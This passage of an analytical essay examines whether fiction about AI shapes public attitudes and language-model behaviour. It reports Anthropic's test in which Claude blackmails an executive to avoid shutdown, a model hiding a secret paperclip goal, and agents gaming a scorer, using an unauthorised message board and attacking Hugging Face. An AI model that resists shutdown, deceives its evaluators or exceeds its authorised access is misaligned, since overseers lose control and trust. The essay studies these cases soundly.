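Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter had similarly found that people's support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whatever the campaign was called. She concluded that people fear the weapons because the weapons themselves are frightening.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder made the most devoted viewers even more opposed. Carpenter and Young conclude that fiction about killer robots has a significant effect on a subculture of fans but not on the general population.

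That conclusion is too strong for the design. The experiment compared people who had just thought about *The Terminator* with people who hadn't thought about it recently. Nearly everyone in both groups had presumably grown up with the film or with jokes about it. The experiment would find no difference between the groups if the film had shaped everyone's views twenty years earlier, or if it had never influenced anyone. The result does show that activists can't add much fear with a name, at least over the few minutes of a survey.

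Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons. This is some evidence against a large influence from films, though people don't always know where their opinions came from, and few would want to cite a film like *The Terminator* as a source.

### Two robots that people came to understand

Researchers who give people a new story avoid some of this difficulty, because they can choose one that the participants haven't met before.

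*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes an experiment in which 75 people met Telenoid, a pale, puppet-sized robot that passes on the voice, expressions and gestures of a human operator. Robots that look nearly human often make people uneasy, an effect known as the uncanny valley, and Telenoid is likely to have this effect. Before the meeting, one group read a short story with Telenoid as its main character, another read a factual leaflet about it, and the rest read nothing. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), which counts 72 participants, adds that the meetings took place in an Austrian technology museum and that the operator didn't know who had read what.

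People who had read the story found Telenoid significantly less eerie than the other two groups did. They also saw it as more human-like, which appeared to account for the difference. The leaflet makes this a better experiment than most, because it provided information about the robot without a plot and didn't have the same effect as the story.

This looks like the effect that worries critics of fiction, in which a story makes people see a machine as more human. But the story made people more comfortable, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about the Terminator. The result is harder to reconcile with the studies by Yam and colleagues, where people felt better about robots after seeing *less* humanity in them. Possibly people find a robot with unexplained feelings creepy, and either a story that explains the feelings or an instruction to ignore them will help.

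However, Telenoid is an odd machine for testing anthropomorphism. A person controlled it and spoke through it, so anyone who attributed human motives to the speaker was right.

*Meaning Through Fiction* has a longer follow-up. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and the domestic robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The 56 students in the final sample filled in questionnaires straight after the film and again online about 16 days later.

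Those who saw *Robot & Frank* said they had a much clearer idea of what service robots could do for old people. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and 0.97 two weeks later. But they were not clearly more willing to use such a robot. That difference was only 0.16 of a point at first and 0.12 later, too small to distinguish from zero in so few people.

Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect route. The film made the concept clearer, students with a clearer concept felt that robots fitted better with their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. The estimate for this chain was 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.70. Only the first link comes from the random assignment, so students who liked robots to begin with may have scored high on both later measures. Appel and colleagues also suggest that understanding a technology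 better may put some people off it, which would help explain why the overall effect was so small.

People can think they have a clear idea of something and still be wrong about it. Most of the students could presumably name more chores for a robot after watching one do chores for an hour and a half. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a factual documentary might have worked as well.

The film would have suited a question about motives. The robot's job is to keep Frank healthy, and it goes along with his burglaries because planning them keeps his mind active. It also tells him that it doesn't care whether anyone erases its memory, which he finds harder to accept than the robot does. Viewers who took that line seriously would come away thinking a robot's motives are less human than HAL's, while those who mainly remembered the friendship would think them more human. The questionnaire asked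 about chores, principles and willingness to use a robot, so nobody knows which happened.

### People who have seen a lot of robots

Surveys can cover a lifetime of viewing, which no experiment can. They don't show what the idea of a frightened public would predict.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films were less negative. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were each weakly linked to better attitudes. *The Terminator* and *2001* were not significantly linked to attitudes.

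*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found that, among 379 older Americans with an average age of 66, those who could recall more film robots were less anxious about robots. People who recalled human-looking robots, or robots they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes. According to Business Standard, the robots people remembered most often included those from *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Wall-E*, and the link with positive attitudes seemed to hold even for unfriendly robots. Waddell said that recalling more portrayals "actually led to" more positive attitudes.

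The survey can't support the causal phrase "led to". Participants could list up to three films, and Penn State's figures show that 160 people remembered one, 129 remembered two and 90 remembered three. That accounts for all 379 participants, so there was no comparison group of people who remembered none. The number of films people listed also depends on their memory, not just their viewing. Someone who is fond of robots will probably recall more than someone who watched the same films without much interest.

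Riek and colleagues are more careful, noting that people who enjoy science fiction may already be interested in technology and more able to imagine living with robots. This could explain the whole correlation even if no film changed anyone's mind. Nearly half of their participants were visitors to a London event built around a screening of *Blade Runner*. These visitors were about to see a robot that copied people's facial expressions, so they can't have been typical of people who dislike robots.

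The same problem would arise if a survey had found the opposite correlation, with people who watch many AI films being more afraid of AI. The films might have frightened them, or people who were already worried might seek out films about AI. A third factor, such as spending a lot of time online, could also expose people to both more films and more alarming news. All three explanations predict the same correlation, so a larger survey of the same kind would measure it more precisely but would not show which is correct. Researchers can account for factors they ask about, such as age, education and interest in technology, but not for those they leave out.

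A better study would survey the same people several times, before and after a big AI film comes out, and test whether opinions changed more among people who saw it than among those who didn't. The people who chose to see the film would still differ from the others, but giving away tickets at random would solve that problem.

The correlations also depend on the question asked. Heavy viewers liked robots more in the surveys by Riek and by Sundar, but were more opposed to robotic weapons in the one by Carpenter and Young. These findings are compatible, since a person can like robots and still oppose arming them, but they make it misleading to say that science fiction makes people for or against AI in general.

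### What does the robot want?

Nearly all the measures in these studies of influence are attitudes, such as eeriness, anxiety, willingness to use a robot, or support for a ban. The complaint about fiction, however, is that it teaches people to believe a real AI would want what people want. People can easily share an attitude without sharing that belief. One person might fear AI because she expects it to resent being a servant, and another because he expects it to care only about something no person would, such as sand. They would give the same answer to a question about fear, although only the first holds the belief that fiction is supposed to have taught her.

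Opinions about autonomous weapons are an especially poor guide to beliefs about motives. A person can oppose the weapons because they might mistake a farmer for a soldier, which has nothing to do with motives. The closest measures are the ratings of Telenoid's human-likeness and the feelings that Yam's participants saw in robots, but neither measures beliefs about goals. None of the studies of fiction's influence asked people what a robot or an AI would want, so they don't test whether fiction influences beliefs about the motives of robots and AI, as the argument requires.

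The fiction studies also all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when most people had never held a conversation with a machine. Films may have less influence on people who talk to an AI every day, or they may shape how those people interpret what it tells them. The longest follow-up was 16 days, while critics worry about impressions that last for decades.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could show each person one of three short films in which a computer locks out a technician. In one film the computer is afraid of dying, in another it is counting sand, and the third gives no motive. A few weeks later, in what is presented as a different survey, the same people could read a news report about a real AI system that had interfered with its own shutdown, then explain in their own words why it did so. Two coders who didn't know which film each person had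 seen could sort the answers into categories such as fear, resentment and devotion to a task.

If films shape beliefs about motives, people who saw the frightened computer should mention fear more often than those who saw the sand-counter. But the experiment would also need a fourth group who saw no film. Heider and Simmel's results suggest that many people in this group would still say the AI was scared, since 33 out of 34 people saw living characters in moving bits of cardboard. The film about the frightened computer could then do little to strengthen that belief, and the film about sand might have the larger effect.

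## Language models trained on stories about AI

Everything Omohundro's chess robot does follows from its reasoning and the goal its makers give it, not from fiction. The claim that people are wrong to expect human motives from AI suits a machine like this, because nobody has put human fears or grudges into it. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, however, run on language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, including plenty about HAL and Skynet. If a model learns how an AI behaves from the same stories people do, those who expect human motives from it could turn out to be right.

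Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant. In situations this later training doesn't cover, the model may fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it absorbed in the first stage. The models that continued Beguš's story about an artificial lover kept writing similar romances, so they evidently reproduce stock ideas about artificial people. That does little harm in a short story, but it could matter if a model behaves like a stock character while doing real work.

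### Models that read about good and bad machines

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed writing about AI in general and hostile descriptions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. This took out about 9 per cent of the text. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents. One model's documents showed AIs taking a harmful option, and the other's showed AIs turning it down and explaining why.

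The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In a scenario based on Agent-4, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' rules or, secretly, to itself. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether a model had learned anything more general.

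The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for the first set of questions after the later training, with an instruction telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| What the model read | First set | Held-out set | First set, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text with AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
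| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misaligned AIs added in roughly the last tenth | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Misaligned AIs added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm, because the researchers removed real web pages from its training data and it made fewer misaligned choices on both sets of questions. However, the model trained on ordinary text favoured one answer position more than the other models did, which may account for part of its 45 per cent score. The options appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50 per cent. The team could also afford to train each model only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance.

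Adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training had a surprisingly small effect. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent on the scenarios that the documents covered, and it didn't rise on the held-out questions. But when the team added such documents only near the end of training, the effect carried over to the held-out questions, where the rate reached 60 or 68 per cent.

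The later training used about two million example conversations, then taught the models to prefer better answers to worse ones. Afterwards, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs from the start made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The models given the bad examples late made more, at 42 and 43 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, removing every example of misaligned AI from the training text could be a mistake.

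Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and most of the effect lasted. The good examples often described an AI that considers the misaligned option and then rejects it, whereas the filtered training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

### Were stories responsible?

The main experiment can't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The blocklist removed news, research and forum arguments about AI as well as stories, and the invented documents included research papers, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters alongside science fiction passages and film plots.

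A smaller experiment by the same team comes closer. The researchers trained models on filtered text and, late in training, added only stories about admirable artificial characters. One collection contained rewritten versions of out-of-copyright novels, such as one in which Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being known only by a special symbol. Tice and colleagues report "negative results", because both collections did far worse than the documents used in the main experiment.

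They offer several possible reasons. A novel spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other people, which leaves little space for the AI's conduct. The successful documents also resembled the test questions more closely, and a small model may struggle to apply the lesson of a raft trip to a decision about its successor. The one partial success was a model told to act as the being with the symbol, which did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that fiction has a special power over models. But it tested only good characters, and a novel about a murderous AI might give the AI's behaviour more space than *Huckleberry Finn* gives to a robot on a raft.

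The answers are also weak evidence about motives. Tice and colleagues wrote misaligned options, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, that would serve a wide range of goals. On Boracay, the frightened computer, the resentful one and the sand-counter could all pick the same option. The documents changed which options the models chose, but nobody can tell from an answer of A or B whether a model chose it out of something like fear or as a means to an end.

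### The executive's affair

The best-known case of a model apparently behaving like a film villain comes from a test by Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the test, in which Claude Opus 4 has access to the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The model discovers that an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

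The researchers designed the scene to force models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and wrote that real deployments would usually offer other options (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The 96 per cent figure is Claude's blackmail rate in this test, not its rate with actual customers.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical account, reproduces an example of the reasoning that led to blackmail. According to that reasoning, the model's primary goal is to serve American interests, decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and the affair gives it leverage. There is no mention of being afraid or badly treated. This is nearly the reasoning of the reef's guardian, which stays on because it has a job to do, and it also matches one of the explanations for HAL. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its behaviour, but this text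 illustrates instrumental convergence well.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded acts like blackmail. Training in other skills might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on patterns from pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Most of the safety training for that generation of models consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model didn't read email or use other tools on its own.

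In this account, Claude then "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues as an AI in such a story would. A model might do this because the prompt has a powerful computer, a guilty secret and a deadline, and a reader familiar with thrillers would expect the secret to come out.

They had some evidence that the model was playing a role. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different, randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Safety training had apparently tied some of the model's good behaviour to a particular character, but the test doesn't show where the role came from.

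Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a model without science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a broader explanation from Anthropic, which blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description also fits much of what alignment researchers write, including papers that explain why an AI might resist shutdown.

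### Stories as a remedy, and advice as another

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether better stories about AI would reduce a model's misbehavior. They had a model write clearly fictional stories, not specifically about blackmail, in which an AI behaves according to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a base model (one that has had only the first stage of training) on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, then on a generic set of conversations to turn it into an assistant. It misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories.

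In a larger experiment, the team combined stories with documents about the constitution, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Because that drop came from the combination, a separate comparison gives a better idea of what the fiction added. When the team added about 12,000 stories to documents of this kind, blackmail and other misbehaviour in the tests fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone.

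These results are more favourable to fiction than those from the smaller models. The Anthropic stories explained the AI's decisions through narration, which may have made them more useful than a story about a loyal companion on a raft. Claude is also far more capable than the smaller models and may be better at applying a lesson to an unfamiliar situation. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

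Another of Anthropic's remedies was a dataset of just 3 million tokens that contained no stories about admirable AIs. In it, a human user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a worthwhile purpose, and asks for advice. The assistant gives a careful answer in line with the constitution. Training on these conversations reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about zero. The fall from 65 to 19 per cent was for blackmail alone, so the figures can't show which remedy is stronger.

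The reasons in the answers seem to have mattered a good deal. When the researchers trained the model on examples of an AI simply declining to misbehave in scenes much like the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the decision, the rate fell to 3 per cent. For the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer in a final step to fit the constitution better. This step made a large difference, as the rate was 19 per cent without it.

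A model can learn to stop blackmailing people in fictional offices without reading any fiction, so it is hard to infer the cause of the behavior from what fixes it. Stories about AIs behaving well might help even if stories about AIs behaving badly played no part in the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure what in their stories helped, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

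Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, though Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenes. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

Researchers could test the effect of fiction directly by training four models that differ only in the text about AI they are trained on. One would get all of it, one would get no stories, one would get no articles or research, and one would get none of the three. To study motives as well, researchers could borrow the technician's offer from Boracay and have Kyle promise that another system would carry on the same work. A model acting only for its mission would then have less reason to blackmail him, but one imitating a frightened computer might do it anyway.

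### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more general theory of how an AI learns to simulate characters. To predict a text well, a language model has to keep track of what the people in the text want. In the paper's example, a short story, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs some representation of David's ambition. After enough training, it can simulate a huge number of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots.

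Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the persona users talk to, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. On this theory, it can be reasonable to ask what the Assistant wants, as it is with a character in a novel, even if the same question makes little sense for the network that produces the Assistant.

The theory explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that someone who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The training doesn't have this effect when the user's request asks for insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which may teach the child to act rather than to bully.

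Some of the evidence comes from models talking as if they were human. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It seems unlikely that anyone trained it to say that it wore clothes.

Marks and colleagues also report a case involving a stranger AI character. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which said it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and wrote that it would keep the subject out of the conversation. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training would encourage this goal. They think the model drew on a typical portrayal of AI in the text it was first trained on.

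A paperclip goal would count as alien under the coding scheme for final goals, but here it came from people. Bostrom's example had been repeated so often that it had become part of the stock picture of an AI, like HAL's red light. The opening words also required a secret, so the answer is evidence of what the model treats as plausible for an AI character, not evidence that Claude cares about paperclips.

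If the theory is right, it considerably weakens the claim about error. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from "unpredictable alien drives". They warn that a model might portray the Assistant as vengeful if the Assistant appears to believe that people have mistreated it. The objection in *If Anyone Builds It*, that a machine needn't have the neural machinery behind vengefulness, may not matter for a model that imitates characters. Its training text describes many vengeful people, and it could act as they would whether or not it feels anything.

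Marks and colleagues cite the work of Tice's team as evidence that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign. In that work, this happened only with models trained on the descriptions late in training. The model trained on them throughout made fewer misaligned choices in the end than the ordinary model.

The theory is also hard to test because it has a ready explanation for behaviour that doesn't look human. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one gave contradictory answers about whether 3 plus 5 is 8. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's limits as an author, since a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, but a defender of the theory could dismiss any alien behaviour as a result of the same limits.

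The most important question for alignment, whether anything besides the Assistant character has goals, remains open. The network may work like an operating system, running the Assistant without any goals of its own. Or it may be a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that plays the Assistant for reasons nobody can understand. In the second case, people could infer about as much about the network from the Assistant's kindness as they could about an actor from the kindness of a character the actor plays.

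### Failures without a clear villain

Both Yudkowsky's alien drives and the familiar vices on Marks's list assume that a misbehaving AI is after something. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines failures that don't fit any goal. It divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by picking the same incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question. Variance is a tendency to answer inconsistently. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the squared bias were 0.1 and the variance 0.3, error-incoherence would be 75 per cent.

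If the technician on Boracay came to shut down the computer on a hundred different mornings and it locked the door every time, the computer would have a large bias, and it would make sense to look for a motive behind its behavior. If it locked the door on some mornings, opened it on others and once ordered unrelated supplies, most of its error would be variance. The paper compares high-bias failures to misalignment and high-variance failures to industrial accidents.

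The paper starts from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and become harder to describe by a single goal. In an artificial test environment, variance, the part of the error that comes from inconsistency, did come to account for most of the error as models grew larger. If powerful AI systems also fail in this way, the vengeful computer and the sand-counter are both poor guides to their behavior because both characters are far too consistent.

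The paper points out that people are often incoherent too, so incoherence doesn't make a machine alien, though it does make it unlike most characters in novels, whose actions usually turn out to be connected. An untidy goal can also be mistaken for no goal. The sand-counter that counts wet grains only when someone is watching would look erratic to anyone who hadn't noticed the inspector. And a system with a low share of variance can still do great damage if its remaining bias is toward something terrible.

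A much more organised failure occurred in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI were taking a test of hacking skill. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

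According to METR, the agents already had a way to produce the required answers within hours, but they believed the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how it worked. A film would probably have the agents escape, take revenge or steal the answers instead.

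Anyone who has sat an exam can understand wanting to pass it, but very few people would break into another organisation to learn how the examiner marks, especially if the exam had no obvious bearing on the rest of their lives. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group, which doesn't fit a simple goal of each agent maximising its own score. At times the agents sounded like people, and one reacted to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!"

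The result looks rather like the machine that was so awkward to dramatise in the Boracay story, one trained into caring partly about the task and partly about the inspector. The human expressions could have come from the first stage of training, and the extreme concern with scoring from later training that rewarded success. This is a guess, since METR wasn't investigating where the motives came from. METR's account of the motives is also provisional, because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

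### What should the good robot want?

Ed Finn, who writes the newsletter Imagination Everywhere, sees Anthropic's corrective stories as a kind of parenting. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), Finn calls the models' reading an "imagination diet" and says people have so far fed them mostly stories about killer robots and vengeful androids. Parents give children stories about bravery and kindness and don't rely on a list of every bad decision in history. Finn argues that removing bad examples isn't enough, because models also need to read about robots behaving well. Finn's argument agrees with the results from Tice's team, where good examples did more than filtering, although most of those examples weren't bedtime stories.

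The comparison with children recalls Moravec's hopes for his "mind children". Finn recognises that building a conscience through stories is hard even with human children, and he does not expect it to be easier with machines. But a child already has human needs and feelings before hearing any stories, while a language model may get even its idea of them from its training text, so the choice of character matters more for the model.

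The AI characters in Anthropic's stories still resemble the human-like friend in many ways. Because models learn about personas largely from human psychology, Kutasov and colleagues wanted the stories to show good "mental health". The characters set healthy boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes their inner monologues. Much of this would also suit a human character. The researchers hope that a model that learns these habits together will extend them to new situations, as a psychologically healthy person would.

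There are sensible reasons to give a language model a humanlike character. Developers know more about how kind people behave under pressure than about how a kind mind devoted to counting sand would, and a familiar character is easier to check. But healthy people usually mind dying, and most people would object to being copied a thousand times or losing their memory every evening. If the model fills in the rest of a human personality, it may fill in those objections too.

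Marks and colleagues therefore want some of the new characters to be less like people. They mention characters that are comfortable being switched off or modified, can coordinate with many copies of themselves, are at ease without lasting memory, and are uncertain about their own nature. They think developers should deliberately add these traits to the training text because fiction seldom includes them. An AI with these traits would care about others as humans do but would not be attached to a single continuing life.

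A model's choices can change without its personality becoming warmer. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, training on documents about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent but had little effect on broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. It did lower scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but later training removed most of those differences.

The new brief is awkward for a writer. If the reef's guardian bravely overcomes its fear to open the door, the story teaches fear along with good behaviour. If it opens the door because the founders asked, without needing to be brave, it is closer to what Marks and colleagues want, but the scene loses most of its suspense. That loss matters less than usual when the story is meant for a language model, which will process the whole text anyway.
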